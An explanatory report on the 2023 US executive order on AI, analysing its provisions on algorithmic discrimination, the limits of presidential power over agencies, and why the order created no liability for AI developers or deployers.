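# The 2023 US executive order on AI: algorithmic discrimination and the responsibility of developers and deployers

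## What was the 2023 order, and whom could it bind?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order covered more than discrimination. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies across eight policy areas, which included national security, privacy and visas for AI researchers. In the civil rights part, Biden told or urged agencies to use existing law against discrimination by AI systems in hiring, housing, lending, public benefits and criminal justice.

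The 2023 order did not divide legal liability for algorithmic discrimination between the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it, although it is sometimes described as doing so. A president acting alone has little power to make such a change.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the officials who run the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Presidents have still issued them since George Washington. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

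The leading case on this limit is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Courts still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

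Executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 congressional report that Richards quotes. A president can impose a duty on a company directly only if a statute already allows it. Biden used two such statutes for the security parts of the order. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the training and testing of very powerful AI models. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered most kinds of model only if their training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which researchers believed no developer had yet done. Under an emergency economic powers law, he told the department to propose rules for cloud computing providers with foreign customers.

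Neither duty was about discrimination. According to the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the test results that companies had to report at first concerned dangers such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. In the civil rights part, Biden relied on agencies to enforce existing statutes and invoked no comparable power over a company that sells a biased hiring tool or a landlord who uses biased software. Under a standard clause near its end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected could not sue under the order itself.

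Presidents can also impose requirements on companies through conditions in federal contracts. An executive order that sets such conditions stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once and without consulting Congress. For example, in 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

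### Commands for departments, encouragement for independent agencies

Even within the government, Biden did not command every agency. Cabinet departments, such as Labor or Housing and Urban Development, answer to the president, but Congress set up independent regulatory agencies to work with less White House control. The usual statutory definition of "agency", reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Title 44 United States Code*, includes these agencies, so the drafters had to exclude them expressly in section 3(a) of the 2023 order. The statute names nineteen, among them the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises much consumer lending; and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the main federal laws against job discrimination,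 is not among the nineteen, but Biden gave it no task by name in the order's civil rights section.

One sentence in section 7.3 contains both kinds of instruction. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant-screening software within 180 days, while the director of the CFPB "is encouraged to" do so. Harris and Jaikaran found no deadlines anywhere in the order for tasks given to independent regulators.

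The conventional explanation for this caution is that presidents had limited power to dismiss the leaders of these agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Influence v. Control Over Independent Agencies* (2015) explains that Congress had allowed presidents to remove them only for cause, which excludes mere political disagreement, so a president could try to persuade them but could not dictate their decisions.

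That account is incomplete. *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2019), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a president may order independent agencies to submit their rules for White House review. Ronald Reagan's administration had believed the same but did not require it, for "policy reasons". The Office of Legal Counsel works for the executive branch, so its view of presidential power is hardly neutral. The removal argument also applies poorly to the two financial regulators whom Biden encouraged in section 7.3. The Supreme Court had already struck down the job protection of the CFPB's director, in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), and of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's director, in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), so Biden could have dismissed either of them. The order probably used the word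 "encouraged" as much because of custom as because of law.

The custom has since largely ended. In Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House before publication. He also barred executive branch employees from advancing a reading of the law that contradicts his own or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorises it. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling likely extends to other commissions that wield executive power, though the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve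 governors the same day. A president issuing Biden's order today could probably write "shall" in most of the places where Biden wrote "encouraged".

### What counts as discrimination

US civil rights law recognises two main forms of discrimination. The first, **disparate treatment**, means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. An employer who sets a résumé filter to reject everyone over 55 commits it, just as if they had rejected those applicants by hand.

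**Disparate impact** means a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. It requires no intent to discriminate. Suppose a warehouse company's software rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Women are more likely than men to have left work to raise children, so the filter rejects women at a higher rate. If the company cannot show that such a gap relates to job performance, the filter has an unlawful disparate impact. Not every civil rights statute allows disparate impact claims.

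The second form matters a great deal for AI because a system that learns from an employer's past hiring decisions can reproduce their pattern without anyone choosing it. A rejected applicant may then be unable to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

Biden's administration used a broader term, **algorithmic discrimination**. The 2023 AI order uses the phrase without defining it. The definition is in section 10(f) of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14091* (2023), a February order on racial equity. The definition covers cases in which "automated systems contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" based on race, sex, religion, age, disability, limited English proficiency, veteran status or other listed traits.

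In this definition, "treatment or impacts" covers both legal forms of discrimination. "Contribute to" includes systems that do not make the final decision, so a ranking that a human recruiter follows is enough. "Unjustified" allows differences that have a good reason, such as a requirement of adequate eyesight for a driving job. The definition does not specify who is responsible for the result. It formally applied only to Executive Order 14091 and did not change what any civil rights statute prohibits.

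### Who builds the system and who uses it

It is hard to determine who is responsible for an automated decision because several organisations are usually involved. For example, a hospital chain might use software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. A **model developer** trained a general AI model on a large amount of text. A **vendor** built a résumé screener on that model and sells it to employers. The hospital chain is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people. "Developer" alone can mean either the model developer or the vendor.

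Bias can enter at any of these points. The model may have learned stereotypes from its training text. The vendor may have told it to favour candidates who resemble past hires. The hospital chain may have set the cut-off score so high that hardly any older applicants pass. Each company also sees only part of the process. The model developer may not know that its model is used to hire nurses, and the hospital chain may never learn what the training data contained. Some companies fill more than one role. A bank that trains its own credit-scoring model and uses it to make lending decisions is both developer and deployer.

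In section 2(d) of the 2023 order, Biden wrote that those who develop AI and those who deploy it must be accountable for meeting standards against unlawful discrimination. But the order's definitions include "floating-point operation" and "watermarking", and not "developer" or "deployer".

Forms of accountability also differ greatly in legal force. **Liability** means that a court or agency can hold a named party responsible for breaching a legal duty, for instance by ordering a landlord to pay damages. A **regulation** is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute and can normally change only through a formal process. **Guidance** is an agency's statement of how it reads the law, and it does not bind the public. If the housing department advises landlords to check their screening software for bias, ignoring that advice is not in itself illegal, and a rejected tenant who sues must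 still prove a violation of the Fair Housing Act or some other statute.

The form of a policy also determines how long it is likely to last. The Federation of American Scientists made this point in *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*, drawing on research for Congress at an earlier change of president. A new president can revoke an executive order immediately, and agencies can withdraw guidance nearly as fast. Regulations take longer to undo, and undoing a statute requires an act of Congress. On discrimination, Biden mostly asked agencies for guidance, coordination and reports.

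### What the order built on

In section 2(d) Biden named three earlier documents as the foundation for this work. The oldest is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. It proposed that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system affects them, and access to a human alternative. It was not binding, and agencies seem to have paid it little attention. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of fifteen federal departments and found that only five mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but often they had started before it appeared or were complying with earlier executive orders. The researchers acknowledge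 that a search of public documents can miss influence that nobody wrote down. Still, their finding helps to explain why supporters of the Blueprint's aims would have wanted a presidential order, which departments have to respond to.

Next, in January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that develops technical standards, published the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. In the 2023 order, Biden told NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, which produces text or images.

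Executive Order 14091 followed in February 2023 and, unlike the other two, gave instructions to agencies. They were to design, buy and use AI in a way that "advances equity", and to consider both consulting their civil rights offices about it and protecting the public from algorithmic discrimination. The order set no specific tasks or deadlines for particular uses of AI. The October 2023 order did, and it made named officials responsible for hiring, housing and public benefits. It also led to binding rules for the government's own AI. Harris and Jaikaran record that the White House budget office issued these to federal agencies as memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024.

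### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 28 March 2024 | The White House budget office issues M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI. |
| 27 April 2024 | The 180-day deadline arrives for guidance on housing and public benefits. |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado enacts a law with duties for both developers and deployers of AI. |
| 29 October 2024 | The one-year deadline arrives for guidance on hiring by federal contractors. |
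| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 18 February 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14215, which tightens White House control of independent agencies. |
| 3 April 2025 | The budget office replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21. |
| 23 April 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies away from enforcing disparate impact rules. |
| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court decides *Trump v. Slaughter*. |
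| December 2026 | The revocation of Executive Order 14110 remains in effect. |

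## What did the order require on algorithmic discrimination?

Most of the order's instructions on discrimination are in section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". The rest are in section 8, on consumers, patients and students, and section 10, on the government's own use of AI. Harris and Jaikaran list nine requirements in section 7 that each have a definite product and a due date. In *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (2024), Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, searched the whole order for any action on fairness or bias and found 22. Some of these are only loosely related, such as support for an "equitable clean energy economy". The list served as an answer key for testing how well AI chatbots could analyse policy.

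Section 2(d) gives the principle behind these tasks. In it, Biden promised not to accept AI that worsens the position of people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". Under the opening words of section 2, agencies had to follow this principle when they carried out the order's other tasks, and only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The principle itself gave agencies no task and placed no duty on companies. Section 2(e) restates the existing rule that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations".

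### Criminal justice

Section 7.1 gave tasks mainly to the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. Its first part covered civil rights enforcement in general, although the section's title mentioned only criminal justice. The Attorney General had to support other agencies in enforcing "existing Federal laws" against discrimination related to AI, and to consider offering guidance and training to state and local investigators and prosecutors. The head of the department's Civil Rights Division had to convene the government's civil rights offices to discuss how they could use their powers against algorithmic discrimination.

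On criminal justice, the order mainly required the Attorney General to give the president a report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, prison management, police surveillance, forensic analysis and crime forecasting. Forecasting software often uses past crime records to predict "hot spots". Those records partly reflect where police patrolled, so the software can send officers back to neighbourhoods they already watched closely. The Attorney General had to recommend safeguards and limits on use, and identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate. Section 7.1 did not tell any police force to stop using a particular tool.

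The remaining clauses dealt with expertise. One concerned recruiting technical specialists into law enforcement. Another required the Attorney General to review earlier work on police misconduct and, if appropriate, reassess the capacity to investigate officers who violate people's rights by using AI.

### Public benefits

In section 7.2(a), Biden told agencies to use their civil rights offices and powers to prevent and address unlawful discrimination that results from AI in federal programmes and benefits. Agencies also had to consider how to consult those offices when designing or buying AI.

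An exemption follows immediately: "This directive does not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement authorities." The order does not explain it. It probably means that an agency's civil rights office gained a role in checking software that decides benefit claims, but not software that selects people for a fraud investigation. It could also mean only that the directive did not tell agencies how to use their enforcement powers against others. Either way, the exemption applied only to section 7.2(a), so it did not limit the Attorney General's tasks or the rules for federal AI in section 10.

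States and localities administer many federally funded benefits, and section 7.2(b) covers the software they use to do so. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to publish a plan for automated systems in the programmes it oversees. The Department of Agriculture, which runs the main federal food aid programme, had to issue guidance to state, local and Tribal administrators. Both documents had to address appeals to a human reviewer and checks on whether outcomes are equitable. The HHS plan also had to address notice to recipients and regular evaluation to detect unjust denials.

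The Department of Agriculture's guidance was also meant to make the logic behind individual decisions open to audit and correction. Suppose a state's software wrongly ends a family's food aid because it counts the same wages twice. A reviewer can find the mistake by tracing the calculation, but may repeat it if they see only the final answer. The clause does not mention the software vendor, which may be the only party that knows how the calculation works.

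### Hiring, housing, credit and disability

Section 7.3 comes closest to addressing the private decisions people usually worry about with biased AI. It required the Secretary of Labor to publish guidance on non-discrimination in hiring with AI and other technology, but only for federal contractors. Most other private employers answer to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which is not among the 43 federal bodies that Kramer and colleagues list as named in the order. For employers without federal contracts, the nearest equivalent was in section 6, which required Labor to publish best practices on AI and workers' well-being, with equity as one of many topics.

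For housing and credit, section 7.3(b) encouraged two financial regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the CFPB, to consider requiring the companies they regulate to evaluate their underwriting models, which help decide who gets a loan, for bias or disparities affecting protected groups. The companies would also evaluate automated property valuations. If a model undervalues homes in Black neighbourhoods, owners there can borrow less against them. The clause also treated AI as a possible remedy, suggesting that companies use "AI tools" to check their own compliance.

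Section 7.3(c) required the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on tenant screening, where criminal, eviction and credit records can produce discriminatory outcomes, and on advertising through digital platforms. An algorithm that shows an advertisement to the users most likely to click on it may show an apartment mostly to white users, even if the landlord never asked for that.

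Section 7.3(d), on disability, encouraged the Access Board, a federal body that writes accessibility standards, to consult the public and give technical advice about AI that relies on biometric data such as eye tracking and gait analysis. For example, a video interview tool that scores eye contact may give a lower score to a blind or autistic applicant for reasons unrelated to the job.

### Health and education

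HHS received the most detailed instructions outside section 7. Under section 8(b), it had to create an AI task force to write a strategic plan. Part of the plan concerned equity, including representative data for new models, results broken down by population group, and monitoring of existing systems for bias. This is one of the few passages on discrimination that deals with how developers build models as well as how organisations use them.

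HHS also had to establish a safety programme with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect and analyse reports of medical errors. The programme had to write specifications for a central record of incidents in which AI harmed patients, "including through bias or discrimination". HHS only had to "consider appropriate actions" to help health providers that receive federal money understand and comply with non-discrimination law.

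Section 8(d) required the Secretary of Education to develop resources, policies and guidance on AI, covering "nondiscriminatory uses" and AI's effects on underserved communities. These materials had to include a toolkit for education leaders on matters such as human review of AI decisions.

### The government's own AI

Section 10.1(b) required the director of the White House budget office to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, the guidance had to contain "required minimum risk-management practices". These were to include, where appropriate, "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination", telling people that an agency is using AI, and offering human consideration and remedies after an adverse decision.

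Under section 10.1(b)(viii), the same guidance only had to make recommendations on testing generative AI for discriminatory output, independently evaluating vendors' claims, and applying the minimum practices to AI that agencies buy. The budget office also had to develop a way to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with the guidance. Section 10.1(i) exempted AI in national security systems.

### How much force each verb carried

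The table starts with commands that had a date and ends with the weakest encouragement.

| Clause | Who had to act | Verb | Deadline (days) | Product or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1(a)(ii) | Attorney General | "shall direct" | 90 | Meeting of federal civil rights offices |
| 10.1(b)(iv), (viii) | Budget office director | "shall issue" | 150 | Guidance on federal agencies' use of AI |
| 7.2(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS | "shall publish" | 180 | Plan on automated systems in state and local benefits |
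| 7.2(b)(ii) | Secretary of Agriculture | "shall issue" | 180 | Guidance for benefits administrators |
| 7.3(c) | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | "shall issue" | 180 | Guidance on tenant screening and advertising |
| 7.1(b) | Attorney General | "shall submit" | 365 | Report on AI in criminal justice |
| 7.3(a) | Secretary of Labor | "shall publish" | 365 | Guidance on hiring by federal contractors |
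| 8(b)(iv) | Secretary of HHS | "shall establish" | 365 | AI safety programme |
| 8(d) | Secretary of Education | "shall develop" | 365 | Resources, policies and guidance |
| 8(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS, then the task force | "shall establish", "shall develop" | 90, then 365 more | Task force and strategic plan |
| 7.1(a)(i) | Attorney General | "shall coordinate with and support" | None | Enforcement of existing law |
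| 7.2(a) | All agencies except independent regulators | "shall use" | None | Civil rights offices' work on federal programmes |
| 8(b)(iii) | Secretary of HHS | "shall consider" | 180 | Steps to help health providers comply |
| 7.1(a)(iii) | Attorney General | "shall consider" | None | Help for state and local investigators |
| 7.3(c) | CFPB director | "is encouraged to issue" | 180 | Guidance on tenant screening and advertising |
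| 7.3(d) | Access Board | "is encouraged" | None | Public consultation and technical advice |
| 7.3(b) | Housing finance and consumer finance regulators | "are encouraged to consider" | None | Requirements to evaluate lending and valuation models |
| 8(a) | Independent regulatory agencies | "are encouraged to consider" | None | Use of their full powers against discrimination and other harms |

Under the wording "shall publish", the Secretary of Labor had to publish something but could choose much of the content. An official who "shall consider" an action must think about it but may then decide to do nothing. A regulator who is "encouraged to consider" an action doesn't have to think about it at all. Section 7.3(b) weakens this request further with the phrases "as they deem appropriate" and "where possible".

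A provision with a strong verb did not necessarily have a strong effect on companies. The order required the housing secretary to issue guidance, but guidance does not bind landlords. It also required the budget office to issue guidance that included mandatory practices, but those practices applied to federal agencies. Section 7.3(b) was the only part of section 7 that mentioned requiring private companies to evaluate their models for bias, and it used the weakest verb.

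Some summaries overstated what the order required of regulators. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that section 5.3 "instructs" the FTC to use its rulemaking power, but the order only encouraged the commission to consider doing so. Kramer and colleagues wrote in their answer key that the CFPB director had to issue housing guidance alongside the housing secretary, but the order did not require the director to do so.

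### What the missing definitions meant

The 33 definitions in section 3 include "crime forecasting" and "testbed", but not "algorithmic discrimination", "developer" or "deployer".

The order gave agencies more than one possible meaning for algorithmic discrimination. Section 7.2(a) refers to Executive Order 14091, whose definition covers unjustified differences for a long list of groups. But several clauses in section 7 refer to "unlawful discrimination", and what is unlawful depends on the statute. For example, Executive Order 14091 lists veteran status, which the Fair Housing Act does not protect. A tenant-screening tool that unfairly marks down veterans would fit that definition without necessarily violating the act. Section 10.1(b)(iv) names both "disparate impacts" and "algorithmic discrimination", so the order apparently does not treat the terms as identical, but it leaves the Office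 of Management and Budget to work out the difference.

The order did not define developer or deployer. It identified organisations by their status under existing law or their relationship to the government, such as federal contractors, regulated entities, benefits administrators and health providers that receive federal funds. In the clauses on discrimination, these organisations are mostly deployers. The Labor Department's guidance, for instance, was for contractors that use résumé screeners, not for the vendors that sell them. No clause in section 7 gives an agency a task aimed specifically at model developers.

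Section 8(a) comes closest to describing the relationship between developers and deployers. It encouraged independent regulators to consider clarifying that the companies they supervise must investigate and monitor "any third-party AI services they use". Under that approach, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model would have to check the model rather than simply trust the seller. The order did not specify the seller's obligations to the bank, which left existing liability unchanged and left each agency to decide how much to expect of vendors.

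### How civil rights groups and industry reacted

Most civil rights and consumer organisations welcomed these provisions in late 2023. In *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the National Fair Housing Alliance praised the order as a "bold step" and did not object to the weak verbs it used for housing regulators. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2023) called it a "much needed first step" towards preventing wider racial disparities in housing and lending. In the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union accurately described the order as invoking "existing civil rights authority".

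The sharpest criticism from rights groups concerned policing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported the order but objected that it did not sufficiently address harmful uses of AI by law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. Caitlin Seeley George, campaigns director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2023), saw a "gaping hole" in the order because its main requirement on police AI was for agencies to write reports. She warned that the order would be "toothless" if agencies did the minimum. She believed AI should not make decisions about hiring, firing, parole or sentencing at all, so she considered "best practices" for such uses a mistake in principle.

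Other groups wanted Congress to legislate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) asked for a civil rights statute that accounts for "unintentional, group based harms", a concept close to disparate impact. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* called on Congress to turn the order's principles into law and prohibit certain biometric recognition technologies.

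Industry was divided. A White House (2023) collection of favourable reactions quoted Microsoft, Alphabet and the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, but left out the Chamber's objections. In its full statement, *AI EO Timeline* (2023), the Chamber complained that short, overlapping deadlines left too little time for outside comment. It also warned the FTC and the CFPB not to treat the order as "a license to do as they please", and cited the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Of the industry complaints, this warning bears most directly on discrimination, because section 8(a) urged independent regulators to consider using their "full range of authorities".

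Other industry representatives focused mainly on different parts of the order. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) offered "top level support" but thought the requirements for powerful general models were badly matched to the risks. BSA (2023), another software trade association, said legislation was still necessary.

The harshest industry response came from NetChoice, an internet trade association. Its *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" and accused Biden of adding new burdens instead of examining how existing rules apply to AI. On discrimination, the order's text contradicts that charge. Section 7.1 is about enforcing existing law, section 7.3(c) concerns how the Fair Housing Act and other statutes apply to screening and advertising, and section 8(a) encourages regulators to clarify where current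 rules cover AI. NetChoice also did not speak for all its members, since Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to other industry groups that welcomed the order (Axios, *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work*, 2023).

The order's provisions on discrimination did not themselves place new duties on private companies. Chilson (2024) argued in testimony to the House of Representatives in March 2024 that the order imposed new regulatory burdens "without Congressional authorization", but that objection is hard to sustain for these provisions.

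### Could Biden have ordered more?

Some critics say the order went too far and others say it did too little, but they cannot both be right about the same clause. How far Biden could have gone in each clause depends on whom it addressed.

Some of what civil rights groups wanted was beyond any president's power. A general ban on AI in private hiring decisions and a new right to sue over unintentional harm would both need a statute. A president also cannot command state and local police, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not compel state officers to administer a federal programme. Biden could offer local police advice and training, or attach conditions to federal grants where Congress had allowed it. Section 13(b) also made every task in the order depend on available funds. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on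 Artificial Intelligence* observed that, without legislation, the work fell to "understaffed" agencies.

Biden could have directly restricted the use of facial recognition by federal law enforcement, because the FBI and the immigration agencies belong to cabinet departments. Section 7.1 only asked for a report, so Fight for the Future had a strong case on this point. But the group's statement did not mention section 10.1(b)(iv), which called for required safeguards whenever federal agencies use AI in ways that affect people's rights. Section 10.1(i) exempts AI in national security systems, but not law enforcement in general.

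Biden could also have used firmer language for some of the bodies that he only encouraged to act. The Access Board, for example, is not among the nineteen independent regulatory agencies that the order excluded from its commands. But firmer language would not have given any regulator new powers. The CFPB, for example, could require lenders to test their models only if a statute allowed it, and it would normally have had to seek public comment before issuing a binding rule.

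The complaint that the order was weak is most convincing for the cabinet departments. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations for cloud providers and told officials to take steps to make safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. But in section 7 he never told Labor or Housing and Urban Development to propose a regulation, although both departments could make binding rules in their fields. He could also have tried to make bias testing a condition of federal contracts, if that served economical and efficient purchasing, as the procurement statute requires.

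The order does not explain this restraint. Speed is one plausible reason, since a department can write guidance within 180 days but usually needs much longer for a regulation. Legal risk is another, because a company can challenge a binding rule in court, and the Chamber had raised the major questions doctrine on the day Biden signed the order. But companies could ignore guidance, and the next administration could quickly withdraw it.

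## Did the order make developers or deployers liable for discrimination?

The order created no new liability for discrimination, either for the companies that build AI or for the organisations that use it. Section 13(c) in the Federal Register text rules out lawsuits under the order against the federal government, its officers "or any other person". In legal usage "person" normally includes companies, so the clause also rules out claims against employers and software vendors. The order's clauses on discrimination did not give companies a duty of care, set a penalty, or explain how a vendor and its customer should share the blame for a biased result.

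Section 13(c) did not take away rights people had under other laws. A rejected applicant could still sue under a civil rights statute if that statute covered the company. Section 13(a) likewise preserved the powers Congress had already given agencies.

### What a liability rule would need

A rule that makes someone liable normally has four parts: a duty, a party who owes it, a standard of fault and a remedy. Suppose Congress had enacted this: "A vendor of hiring software must test it every year for disparate impact, and must compensate any applicant who loses a job because the vendor carelessly failed to test." The duty is to test, the vendor owes it, the standard is carelessness (negligence), and the remedy is compensation. Under a stricter standard, the vendor would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

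A law that covers both the vendor and the employer also needs a way to divide damages between them. A common solution is joint and several liability, which lets the applicant collect the full amount from either company. That company may then claim a share from the other.

Four clauses of the order come closest to such a rule, but each lacks most of the parts.

| Clause | Duty | Who owed it | Standard of fault | Remedy for the person harmed |
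|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(d) | Meet unnamed "standards" against unlawful discrimination | "Those developing and deploying AI", with no division between them | None | None |
| 2(e) | Obey existing law | "Organizations" | Whatever existing law sets | Whatever existing law provides |
| 8(a) | Check and monitor third-party AI, if a regulator chose to clarify this | Regulated companies, as deployers | None | None |
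| 4.2(a)(i) | Report to the government | Developers of very powerful models | None for discrimination | None |

The guidance that Biden ordered in section 10.1(b) bound federal agencies as deployers of AI. But the White House budget office oversaw it, and under section 13(c) the order itself created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

### What the order said about accountability

Section 2(d) of the order calls for holding "those developing and deploying AI" accountable to standards against "unlawful" discrimination, and it is probably the source of the belief that the order allocated liability. It names both groups together without specifying what either owes. Because the standards concern unlawful discrimination, their content has to come from other laws. An official could have cited the sentence as a reason to investigate a vendor as well as its customer, but only if a statute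 already covered the vendor.

In section 2(e), Biden went slightly beyond existing law by promising that the government would "enact appropriate safeguards" against several harms, including "unintended bias". The sentence doesn't assign any agency to write new rules, although it sounds like a promise of them.

Section 8(a), on checking third-party AI services, is more specific about who should act. It refers to "clarifying the responsibility of regulated entities", which implies that these companies were already responsible for the checks.

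Banking shows what such checks could involve. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal to treat discrimination as a form of "model risk", alongside the other errors in financial models that banks already had to manage. The guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called for people independent of a model's developers to assess it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also recommended continuous monitoring. A bank that bought a credit-scoring model would therefore have someone other than the vendor test it for racial disparities, and would repeat the tests as its customers changed.

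This approach puts the burden on the deployer and affects the vendor only indirectly. A bank that expects questions from its regulator may refuse to buy a model without seeing test results. But a vendor with few competitors can decline to share them, and section 8(a) gave the bank no right to see them. It only encouraged regulators to emphasise or clarify their expectations for the transparency of AI models.

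### The reporting duty for powerful models

The only firm duty the order placed on model developers was in section 4.2, which required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Commerce Department. A foundation model is a large general model that others can adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) limited "dual-use" to models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control.

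These companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). They also had to report the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", in which testers try to make a system fail.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would have to tell the department if it planned to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations within six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The company would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions.

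Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. A vendor that trained a small résumé screener on a client's hiring records would not have had to report, however biased the screener was. A vendor that built its product on another company's model would not have had to report either, unless its own additional training passed the threshold. Even for the largest developers, section 4.2 required only that they provide information, so a company could report poor test results and still release its model.

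### Did companies have to report tests for bias?

The order's text supports arguments both for and against a duty to report the results of bias tests. Section 3(d) defines red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the reporting requirement in section 4.2 uses that term. Until NIST published testing guidance, reports "shall include" results on four subjects, none of which is discrimination: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. But "include" suggests a minimum rather than a complete list. NIST also had to write its guidance to help developers release "trustworthy" systems, and its own framework counts managing harmful bias as part of trustworthiness. NIST could therefore have made the results of bias tests reportable by including the tests in its guidance.

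But companies had to report only "relevant" tests, based on NIST's guidance. The definition in section 3(d) describes what red teams commonly look for, not what a company must disclose. The four interim subjects all relate to security, and so does the statute behind the duty, the Defense Production Act. It defines national defence to include military production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and space, but not civil rights. A company could have objected that the act gave Commerce no power to demand bias tests. Commerce might have answered that a face recognition system that often misidentifies dark-skinned soldiers is also an unreliable military tool.

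Commerce left the question open in its proposed rule. It copied the definition that mentions discriminatory outputs and reserved the right to ask for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, which could have covered bias. But when it explained why it needed red-team results, it listed the same four subjects as the order and did not mention discrimination.

NIST's drafts suggested more clearly that bias would be left out. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* confirms that NIST's AI Safety Institute wrote them under section 4.1(a)(ii), on which the reporting duty depended. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covered only deliberate misuse and expressly excluded "bias, discrimination, and hallucination". It referred developers to other documents for those risks, including the Blueprint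 for an AI Bill of Rights.

Two advocacy groups objected that misuse and discrimination overlap. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) pointed out that people can deliberately use a foundation model to discriminate. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that bias can also make tests for misuse less accurate, causing false alarms and missed dangers. For example, a safety filter might miss a request for help with a weapon if someone writes it in a dialect the filter handles badly. EPIC's argument is more useful for NIST's purpose because it gives a security reason to measure bias.

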